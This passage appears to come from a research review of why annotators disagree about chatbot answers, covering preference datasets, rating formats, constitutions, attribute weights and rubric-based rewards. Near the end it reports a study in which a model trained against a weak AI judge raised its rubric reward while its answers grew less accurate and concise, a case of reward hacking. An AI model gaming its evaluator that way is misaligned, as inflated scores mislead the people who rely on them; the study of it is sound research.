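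Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.229 for averaging the ratings, 0.158 for taking a majority vote and 0.039 for using only unanimous cases. They conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. They may be right, but the signal isn't necessarily pluralism. Averaging reduces noise, and it preserves how strongly people felt, which a majority vote can discard. Using only unanimous cases probably did badly in part because raters gave different scores in about 85 percent of cases, which would have left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers to train on.

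### Choosing between two acceptable answers

Some disagreement may exist only because annotators have to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each answer was acceptable, without choosing between answers. The study covered 107 prompts, each with three answers and three judges. On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), at least two answers each had majority approval. For a question about Malaysia's independence, for example, both 1957 and 1963 could be acceptable dates, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

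The 79 percent figure mostly reflects how readily participants approved answers. They accepted 65 percent of the answers they saw. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers approved by a majority. So the figure doesn't show that participants agreed on which answers were acceptable, although their written reasons suggest that they thought through many of their approvals.

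When individual participants judged the three answers, they accepted both answers in 41 percent of the possible pairs and rejected both in 11 percent, so in about half of all comparisons acceptability alone would give them no reason to pick one over the other. If two people accept both answers and choose by coin flip, they will disagree half the time, and a preference dataset will record those disagreements even though both people would have been content with either answer.

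But someone can accept two answers and still clearly prefer one. Petrova and colleagues let people declare a tie, and they did so in only 10 percent of judgments about the overall winner and 65 percent of judgments about trust, ethics and safety. Most people therefore said they had an overall preference, even when neither model seemed safer to them.

The Malaysian study is also small, and its prompts aren't typical because Chua and colleagues chose questions on which culture, religion, language or region might affect what counts as acceptable. They intended one answer to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position. On sensitive prompts, though, the models sometimes gave similar, cautious replies, which may have made it easier to accept several. A larger study could ask people to approve or reject each answer and then choose a favorite, which would distinguish people who object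 to the answers they didn't choose from those who merely like another one more.

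## Underspecified requests and rating instructions

If underspecification causes much of the disagreement, a developer could reduce that disagreement by supplying the missing facts or criteria, without overriding anyone's taste. Researchers have looked for such gaps by reading disputed pairs, and some have filled them to see what changes. In the most direct test with human judges, extra context removed only about a tenth of the disagreement.

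### Reading disputed pairs one by one

The necklace example comes from Zhang and colleagues, who conducted the most detailed study of this kind. They obtained individual annotators' labels for two datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators chose the better answer in each pair and said whether it was significantly or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

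They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had a significant preference. By this definition, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were disputed. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite answers.

The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, giving each pair as many causes as seemed to apply.

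| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

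The columns add up to about 160 percent because many pairs had more than one cause. With samples this small, a figure of 20 percent has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The large differences on refusals and safety are probably because MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

The coders had to infer these causes because they could see the answers but not the annotators' reasons. They agreed on the set of causes much more often than chance would predict, but far from always (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). They also coded only disputed pairs, and answers often differ in length even when the annotators all agree on the winner, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the dispute.

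The study is also poorly suited to measuring noise. None of its ten causes covers annotators who skimmed or didn't care. The "errors" category refers to mistakes in the answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. The selection rule also excluded disputes in which everyone's preference was slight. Those are probably the noisiest, since people in the three-day retest repeated only 59 percent of their slight preferences. The coding shows that most strong disputes have a plausible explanation other than carelessness, but it can't show how often that explanation is right.

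The 20 to 22 percent for underspecification may be too low. Zhang and colleagues used this code when the two answers addressed different, valid readings of the request. For example, one user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a database prompt and asked what to do next. But users can also leave out how long, technical or heavily formatted an answer should be, and the coders classified disputes about these as style. If missing instructions caused those disputes too, underspecification might explain most of the disputed pairs.

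### Gaps in the prompt and gaps in the guidelines

A prompt can omit a fact about the user's situation, such as who a necklace is for. Only the user can supply it, and their answer resolves the ambiguity for their own request but not for other users' requests.

Rating guidelines can omit a rule for judging, such as how to weigh a small factual error against a clearer explanation. Knowing more about the user often won't fill that gap. The developer has to choose a rule, which then shapes the answers everyone gets.

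Some disputes, such as the one over the length of the necklace answers, could come from either gap.

### Supplying the user's context

An early attempt to model the missing context came from Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They proposed predicting a choice in two steps, by first identifying the context and then judging the answers within it. The approach rests on a simple bound on how far a reward model's estimate of the gap between two answers' scores can be from the true gap:

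total error ≤ error when using the true context + change in the estimate from using the guessed context instead

A model that judges well in a known context therefore has only one remaining problem, which is to find out the context.

To test the judging step, the team had GPT-4 write more than 20,000 examples in which the context decides the choice. In one, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer emphasizes nutrition and history, which makes it better for a student in a nutrition class. The other emphasizes economics and is better for a student entering a business competition. Without the context, models were right about half the time, by design. With a one-sentence criterion, a large Llama model reached 92.5 percent, a smaller model trained on such examples reached 98.5 percent, and human checkers matched the intended choice on 97 of 100 examples.

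These pairs show that context can matter, but not how often it does in practice, because the researchers designed them so that the choice was easy once the context was known. They also tested 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4 to guess a likely context from the prompt and the two answers. The guesses raised the large Llama model's accuracy only from 77.8 to 78.8 percent. The small gain is unsurprising, since the guesses contain no new facts about the voter. They may help a model get closer to the accuracy ceiling, but they can't raise the ceiling.

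The specially trained model's accuracy rose from 77.2 to 90.9 percent when GPT-4 saw the vote before writing the context, but such a context can reveal the voters' choice. Reward models may also ignore context. When the researchers added an instruction to prefer bad answers, one ordinary reward model still picked the voters' preferred answer 65 percent of the time.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether context makes people agree. GPT-4o first classified 3,580 requests from five datasets. It labeled 76 percent as open-ended, 19 percent as subjective and 18 percent as missing essential information, with some requests in more than one category. Three language models all judged that 1,881 of the requests, or 53 percent, needed more context.

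The team supplied that context as up to ten follow-up questions with answers. For a request for a Swiss travel itinerary, these might give the budget, the preferred activities and the number of travelers. Three people then judged each of 100 comparisons for each of three pairs of models. In one version they saw no context, in another only the judges saw it, and in the third the models had also seen it before answering. The published results imply these rates at which two judges gave the same verdict, with a tie counting as a verdict:

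| Models compared | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 39% | 48% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 48% | 51% | 53% |

Giving context to the judges alone raised average agreement from 45 to 50 percent, removing about a tenth of the disagreement. The gains in the last column are larger, but there the judges were also comparing different answers. Malaviya and colleagues use another measure, the share of judges who side with the most common verdict. On that measure, only one of the six gains was statistically significant, the 9-point rise for Claude and Llama when both judges and models had the context.

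Context may have done less than these figures suggest. Judges who saw it had to check whether each response met each requirement before giving a verdict, and that checking alone could raise agreement. The figures could also understate the effect of context, because language models invented the questions and answers that supplied it and may have missed the facts that mattered most. People who checked a sample considered about three quarters of the questions important.

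Judges who had the context mentioned style, length and other surface features less often when explaining their choices. The context could also change which model won. Without it, Gemini beat GPT-4o by 49 to 40 percent in the majority verdicts. When both judges and models had it, GPT-4o won by 53 to 33 percent.

### When a stated preference applies

People can agree almost perfectly when a situation determines the answer. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied when an assistant should act on a user preference it remembers. In one example, the remembered preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand and nothing else, and the user wants help choosing a drink at a counter in a market. The preference applies if the user can afford anything there, but the assistant should set it aside if their prepaid wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Two annotators judged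 400 such situations and agreed 99.25 percent of the time on whether the preference applied.

The annotators knew the preference and only had to decide whether it applied. This is easier than deciding which of two answers is better, because they didn't have to weigh one good quality against another. The researchers had also designed each situation to point one way, and had revised 112 of the situations beforehand.

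The same two people also marked which of four replies were acceptable in each situation. They agreed on 87.7 percent of individual replies, although one reply in every set was designed to answer an unrelated request. They chose exactly the same replies in only 62 percent of situations. People who agree that the coffee preference doesn't apply can still disagree about whether a reply should mention it.

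Discarding disputed cases can also produce high agreement. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark on a similar question, had three annotators label each case and kept only the unanimous ones. It left out borderline cases, such as those about whether an unusual formatting style suits a formal message. Its labels are useful for testing models on clear cases, but they can't show how often people agree about formatting, one of the most common sources of dispute in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

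### Ratings and rankings

Guidelines also determine how people are asked for their preferences, which can change the preferences they report. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, direct comparisons of the same answers. The two methods disagreed on 58 percent of 500 comparisons, including cases where only one method gave a tie. Whole-number scores tie easily, so the rate of reversals must be lower. The researchers suggest that people gave higher scores to denser answers but looked more at accuracy when comparing answers side by side.

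The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI's scores and another on the same AI's rankings, then used each to select the best of several answers from one language model. When people compared answers directly, the ranking-based model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-based model raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers separately, the gains were 4 points for the ranking-based model and 5 for the score-based model. A developer could therefore choose a different method depending on whether people compare or score answers in the final test, although the one-point difference under scoring is small.

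In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people both score answers and choose between them directly. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two people on each pair. They were asked to judge "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined. A person's scores and direct choices agreed 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different people agreed when both compared the answers directly (59 percent). The preference reversed in only 12 percent of cases, and in the other 28 percent the person had no preference in one of the formats.

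The format explains only part of this inconsistency. The annotators did the two tasks at different times, and nobody repeated a task in the same format, so ordinary wavering could explain much of it.

Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format didn't in the other. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a little more than 0.1 for unrelated sets of that size. If vague prompts were the main cause, we would expect the same prompts to cause strong disagreement in both formats. But with only two annotators per pair, many vague prompts would show no strong disagreement by chance, so the low overlap is weak evidence against that explanation.

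### Clearer guidelines and written principles

More detailed guidelines don't reliably raise agreement. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared coarse and fine-grained rating instructions for long answers to medical questions. The fine-grained instructions improved agreement between an AI judge and medical experts on correctness when ratings used a three-point scale, but the coarse ones worked better for relevance. Judges can check for errors once they know where to look, while relevance may depend more on the answer as a whole.

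Examples may help in addition to rules. The report on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the public reward model that trailed Arena's own, describes an experiment in which people relabeled verified pairs. Working alone, they matched the verified labels 81 percent of the time on one group of tasks and 76 percent on another. With AI tools and similar examples that others had already labeled, they matched 93 and 84 percent. The tools let annotators check facts, so part of the gain may come from knowledge they had lacked. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found a similar effect for AI judges of privacy problems, which agreed more with each other after seeing human annotations for the same prompt. In both cases, the examples may also have taught judges to copy earlier annotators' tastes.

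A written list of principles often doesn't settle which of two answers is better. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for an AI. For pairs of answers from two safety datasets, they had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each principle favored. Principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and on some other pairs no principle favored either answer. Buyl and colleagues point out that more specific principles would conflict less but apply to fewer cases.

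Where the principles agreed, human labels contradicted them 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests describing them as misreading or ignoring the principles. Both descriptions seem too harsh. The researchers chose the list of principles after the annotators had finished, so the annotators couldn't have followed it, and GPT-4o may have misread some of the principles.

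Judges can also read the same principle differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five AI models whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, more than half of the conversations drew a dissent from at least one model. Five judges would produce the same result if each independently departed from the usual reading 13 percent of the time.

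The team then used a language model to rewrite five of the vaguest rules. They gave one AI judge 12 different instructions for interpreting each rule and measured how much its judgments disagreed, on a scale from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split). Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, and the revised rule required that answers "not promote or condone" them. An answer that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the paper cautions that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule means what its author intended.

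### Could enough specification remove most disagreement?

A developer could trivially get annotators to agree on nearly every pair by telling them always to pick the shorter answer, but the annotators wouldn't necessarily like the results. Pitis and colleagues describe a similar limit for context. If the context names the preferred answer, predicting the choice is easy, but finding the right context is as hard as producing the right answer. A more realistic claim is that a few facts and rules that a developer could obtain would settle most disputes.

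The evidence so far on filling gaps in the prompt is discouraging but limited. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, adding nearly ten invented details to each request left most of the disagreement in place. Details from the actual user might reduce it more, especially if the user also judged the answers. But the assistant would have to ask for those details, and current evaluation methods can discourage asking. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to underspecified requests, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94.

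Gaps in the guidelines are harder to fill, because people may disagree about what the rule should be. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and that developers shouldn't train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A developer can pick one of these rules and train annotators to apply it. Annotators would then agree more often, but some people would still want the other rule, and the labels would no longer reflect their view.

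*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing written principles with human decisions on specific cases, drawn from a range of cultures, much as courts use precedents. Cases can show how to apply a vague rule without its wording having to cover every situation. But on a contested case, the result may depend on who decides. A developer could find out how much disagreement a rule hides by asking annotators which answer the rule favors and which they would want themselves.

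## Splitting one preference into several objectives

Rating guidelines can list every quality that matters and still leave annotators to decide how much each one counts. Researchers look for such conflicts between objectives by collecting judgments of separate attributes and working out how each judge combines them. In the largest study, AI judges that chose different winners still agreed on most of the clear differences between the answers. There is much less evidence about people, and it can't yet show whether their priorities stay the same over time.

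### A weighted sum of attributes

For each attribute, a judge says which answer has more of it. Researchers record +1 for answer A, −1 for answer B and 0 for no clear difference, then predict the overall choice from a weighted sum:

P(judge picks A) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d is a recorded judgment, and each w is the weight of that attribute in the judge's choices. An attribute that counts against an answer, as length might, gets a negative weight. The constant b covers any general bias toward A, such as a habit of picking the first answer. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between two scores broken into parts, and researchers fit the weights in the same way.

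Suppose Ana and Ben compare the two necklace answers. Both say the long answer is more thorough, the short one is quicker to use, and the two are equally accurate.

| | Thoroughness | Speed | Accuracy | Weighted sum | Chance of picking the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments they share | +1 | −1 | 0 | — | — |
| Ana's weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Ben's weights | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1.0 | 27% |

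Ana and Ben agree about every attribute, and both care most about accuracy, but they would pick the same answer only 39 percent of the time. Each would repeat their own choice 61 percent of the time. If all their weights were three times as large, they would agree 9 percent of the time and repeat themselves 91 percent of the time. Larger weights in the same ratios describe a person who has the same priorities but follows them more consistently.

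To work out these weights, researchers need many pairs in which the attributes vary separately. If the more thorough answer were always the slower one, they could infer only the difference between Ana's two weights from her choices, and weights of 3 and 2 would fit those choices as well as 1.5 and 0.5.

### Agreement among 21 AI judges

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Twenty-one language models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, picked the better answer in each pair and separately judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy and warmth. Each model answered every attribute question twice, with the answers in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million queries in total.

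Two judges picked the same winner 74 percent of the time on average, about as often as people do. The researchers compared only attribute judgments in which a judge named the same answer whichever one came first. They also left out the two smallest models, which named the second answer about 80 percent of the time regardless of its content. Among the other 19, judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9 percent of attribute comparisons, and judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus". In one example, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 judged one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer judged the other more insightful.

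Much of this consensus depends on which judgments the researchers kept.

| Attribute judgments counted | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Share of comparisons usable when winners differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that held in both orders | 91.9% | 85.9% | 22% |
| First order only | 78.5% | 69.5% | 48% |

Keeping only repeated answers removes many random slips. If slips explained all the disagreement in the second row, this filter would raise agreement from 69.5 to about 90 percent, above the 85.9 percent that Cao and colleagues found. The judges named an overall winner only once, so the researchers couldn't filter those choices this way. When they used a single reading for both, the advantage for attributes disappeared, with agreement at 76.5 percent on attributes and 76.7 percent on winners.

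A smaller advantage remained for 20 attributes on which individual judges usually gave clear and consistent answers. Judges agreed on those 81 percent of the time, even with a single reading. But they often disagreed about whether an attribute differed at all. When the researchers counted "no clear difference" as a third answer, kappa was lower for attributes (0.43) than for winners (0.49). The study is good evidence that judges agree about clear differences, but it doesn't show that they see answers in much the same way overall.

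### Disagreement about facts

Judges agreed least on some of the attributes that matter most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 64.2 percent of the time about which answer was more factually accurate and 66 percent about which had the more correct final answer, compared with 91.5 percent about which was more harmful.

If two judges disagree about whether A or B is more accurate, they disagree about facts rather than values, and at least one of them is wrong. A developer can check the facts instead of deciding whose priorities to follow. In the weighted sum, such a dispute changes the recorded judgments d but not the weights.

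The overall choice can also bias the attribute judgments that are supposed to explain it. Among the 19 judges, agreement on factual accuracy was 85 percent across all pairs and 64 percent when the winners differed. Agreement on "hallucination rate", meaning how much of an answer is made up, was 92 percent in both cases, although the two questions are closely related. Agreement on accuracy may be lower when the winners differ because views about accuracy often decide the winner, or because of a halo effect, in which a judge that favors an answer overall also rates it as more accurate. A halo effect would make the fitted weight on accuracy too large, because the attribute judgment would partly repeat the choice.

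### How much the judges' weights differ

Cao and colleagues then fitted a separate set of weights to each judge's choices. Each judge's weights were stable. Those fitted to two random halves of its data had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.99, after a standard correction for the smaller samples. The average correlation between different judges was only 0.61. Estimation error accounts for a little of that gap, since simulated judges with identical weights had a correlation of 0.94. In a version that used the same attribute judgments for every judge, one Gemma model weighted following instructions above correctness, and another weighted empathy above correctness.

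These differences had less effect on the judges' choices than the correlation suggests. With a judge's own attribute judgments and weights, the formula predicted 82.2 percent of its choices. Substituting one Qwen model's weights lowered this to 79.9 percent, while substituting that model's attribute judgments instead lowered it to 73.9 percent. Cao and colleagues caution that the two substitutions aren't equally large, so comparing them doesn't establish which factor causes more disagreement. But many of the 87 attributes overlap, such as depth, detail and informativeness, and quite different weights on them can lead to the same choice.

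Even when two judges had clear views on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent across all pairs. They may have weighted the attributes differently, or individual judges may have been inconsistent. The researchers can't separate these explanations because they didn't ask the judges to choose a winner twice. The rate may also be lower than 26 percent because pairs with many clear differences are probably easier to judge.

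If judges differ mainly in their weights, a developer should be able to adapt one to a new standard by changing only the weights. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments and learned new weights from the labels in each dataset. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5 to 72 percent, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding RM-Bench, a dataset whose answers differ clearly in style, lowers the average gain from 5.5 points to 4, so the gain on RM-Bench alone must have been nearly 30 points.

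Reweighting helped most when labels were scarce. With 256 labels per dataset, it beat fine-tuning on all four judges tested. With all the labels, fine-tuning won on three of the four, so the labels contained information that a weighted sum of fixed judgments couldn't use.

The new weights don't necessarily describe anyone's priorities. Always choosing the wordier answer matches 79 percent of the labels in the Nectar dataset but only 27 percent in PPE Best-of-K. Cao and colleagues point out that such reversals depend partly on how each dataset's creators put the pairs together.

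### Seven people and 23 pairs

In a small test from the same study, seven raters judged 23 pairs, choosing an overall winner and then answering two or three attribute questions about each pair. They agreed on 62.1 percent of the winners and 92.3 percent of the attribute comparisons. When two raters chose different winners, they still agreed on 89.9 percent of the attribute comparisons.

The researchers selected the pairs in a way that favored this result. They chose 21 pairs on which AI judges had disagreed about the winner, and they looked for differences that would be easy to inspect. The pattern reversed on the two control pairs, where everyone agreed on the winner but only 84.7 percent of the attribute judgments matched. Cao and colleagues say the test shows that the pattern can occur in people, but not how common it is.

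They also warn that choosing a winner first may have influenced the attribute answers. If raters credited their favorite with more good qualities as a result, those with different favorites would have disagreed more about attributes, so this effect probably didn't cause the high agreement.

The larger problem is that nobody in this study judged the same pair twice. In the three-day retest of chatbot answers, people repeated only 59 percent of their slight preferences, so inconsistency alone could produce 62.1 percent agreement on close pairs. The researchers also couldn't have estimated anyone's weights from 23 choices per person.

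### Rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had used a simpler division, between helpfulness and harmlessness. More than 70 crowdworkers ranked answers to provocative questions once for each. The helpfulness ranking ignored safety, so a detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

In the project's first two weeks, workers judged whether an answer was safe and ranked the answers in a single step, and they often disagreed with the researchers about what counted as harmless. Under a new procedure, they first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm, and then ranked the answers. The paper reports that this change raised agreement between workers and researchers in quality checks by "approximately 15%", without specifying whether this means percentage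 points. The change was distinct from the separation of the two rankings, so the increase is better evidence for clearer instructions than for splitting a preference into objectives.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) tested the split directly by having crowdworkers compare answers either by rating helpfulness and safety separately or by giving one overall preference.

| What the workers judged | Agreement between workers |
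|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 69.0% |
| Safety only | 66.5% |
| Overall preference | 61.7% |

In the Safe RLHF test, workers disagreed about a fifth less often on helpfulness than on overall preference, and about an eighth less often on safety. We would expect this if some workers had trouble weighing helpfulness against safety, or weighed them differently. But most of the disagreement remained when workers judged one objective at a time. In the finished BeaverTails dataset, workers agreed on 62.4 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9 percent of harmlessness comparisons. These rates are no higher than the rate for overall preference in the Safe RLHF test, so the benefit of splitting may be no larger than ordinary variation between batches of answers or groups of workers.

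Helpfulness is itself a mixture of qualities, such as relevance, detail and clarity. Some of the disagreement about helpfulness may arise because people weigh these qualities differently, which a split into two objectives can't reveal.

### Finding the attributes in the data

Lists of attributes can leave out what annotators respond to. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derive features from the answers themselves. Their method turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.

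To find out what a feature means, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which it is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the answers. A second model uses this description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those labels match its activity better than chance. Finally, they fit a weighted sum of the features to predict people's choices, after adjusting for length.

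They applied the method to seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They measured success by AUC, the chance of ranking a pair that A won above a pair that B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model they trained on the same data averaged 0.766. On average, the features captured 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

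That share varied from 93 percent on votes from LMArena to 30 percent on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies. The 93 percent is a share of what one 3-billion-parameter reward model could predict, not of everything there is to predict, and that model's AUC on the LMArena votes was only 0.716.

The method also found that people favored opposite qualities in different datasets. The table shows how much a feature changed an answer's predicted chance of winning.

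| Dataset | The answer… | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| PRISM | keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| Community Alignment | emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators preferred them when a request was dangerous. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues warn that combining such datasets may give a model contradictory signals. But the people, questions and instructions all differed between datasets, so these opposite preferences don't show that the groups hold opposite values.

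The negative weight on sustainability in Community Alignment may reflect a dislike of digressions rather than indifference to the environment. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, and 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as politically left or center. A reward model could wrongly apply the negative weight to questions on which sustainability matters.

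### Weights for individual annotators

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much each feature's weight varied between people. The preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists varied most. Its average weight was −0.37, meaning that most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation between people was 0.42. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. The researchers estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs.

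This is better evidence of pluralism than a count of people who chose paragraphs, because the estimate allows for the random variation that arises when each person makes a limited number of choices. The weight also varied with age, gender and education. Still, some of the variation might come from how people pictured the user, or from the kinds of questions they asked.

The researchers used up to 16 of each person's conversations to learn how much weight that person gave to paragraphs. Using this weight to predict preferences in the person's other conversations raised AUC by at most 1.1 percent. Like the small gains from other personalized models, this small gain could mean that people have similar preferences, or that few pairs of answers differed in their use of paragraphs. The researchers needed fewer conversations to get a benefit when they trained on those in which the answers differed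 most in format.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

The same person may reasonably weigh the qualities of an answer differently for a medical question and a birthday poem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that allows for this. It scores each answer on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network weights the objectives according to the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a risky request and hardly at all for a math problem.

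Most of the objectives gave higher scores to longer answers. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiples so that the adjusted scores no longer rose with verbosity in a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same base. It did much better on reasoning and on difficult chat comparisons. But on older preference test sets it scored 74.3 and the ordinary model scored 74.9, so splitting the score into objectives didn't help there. ArmoRM gives the objectives the same weights for everyone who judges a given prompt. It can learn that speed matters more for some questions than for others, but it can't represent Ana and Ben's disagreement about the necklace.

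More recent models learn the objectives too. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that use the prompt to weigh 20 small scoring components, called experts. Two such models predicted Reddit choices with 70.4 and 68.6 percent accuracy, compared with 65.5 percent for the fixed features of Movva and colleagues. On a larger mixed dataset, the gap was more than 20 percentage points. Flexible weights may explain only part of the improvement, because the models with experts also started from an existing reward model.

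A component's weight measures how much its scores count on a given prompt, but not which answer it favors. Even a heavily weighted component has no effect on the choice if it scores both answers equally. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the difference between the component's two scores. When they used this product to pick each component's most telling examples in the Reddit data, the component favored the same answer as the whole model 93 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent when they used the weight alone.

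### Rubric rewards

Rubric rewards also add up separate judgments, but someone sets the weights in advance instead of learning them from choices. With an AI judge's yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, the usual formula is:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

Negative weights mark undesired criteria, and the formula ignores their signs when adding them up. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

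Developers can use rubrics even where they have answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which checkable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone. Other researchers have used rubrics to penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

Judges often agree about single criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on medical and science questions. A 120-billion-parameter judge matched the majority on about 92 percent of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper judge, matched it on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. A common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer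 met only one.

Such mistakes matter more once a model trains on the resulting reward. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the scores given by three stronger models leveled off. At the start of medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39 percent of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit. By the end, they rejected 65 percent.

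The 120-billion-parameter judge prevented most of these errors but couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Strong AI judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original, while strong judges without them preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. A rubric with no criterion for concision gives it zero weight, even if nobody intended that.

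Listing criteria without weights leaves the judge to decide how to trade them off. Cao and colleagues gave four AI judges a rubric of six attributes, and compared this with having each judge give a separate verdict on each attribute and combining the verdicts with learned weights. The rubric raised agreement with the reference labels by 1 to 3 points, and the learned weights raised it by 2 to 5 points. The learned weights did better than the rubric for three of the judges and about equally well for the fourth.

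### Whose weights, and when

Knowing that a disagreement comes from different weights doesn't explain why the weights differ. Ana and Ben may have lasting priorities, may weigh the qualities differently on another day, or may be picturing different users. Any of these could produce the votes they cast on the necklace pair.

Researchers could re-estimate each person's weights weeks later, or add the missing fact and see whether the weights converge. The stability Cao and colleagues found can't replace either test, because it comes from two halves of one collection and from AI models that didn't change in between. People's weights may be less stable, as the kidney experiment suggested.

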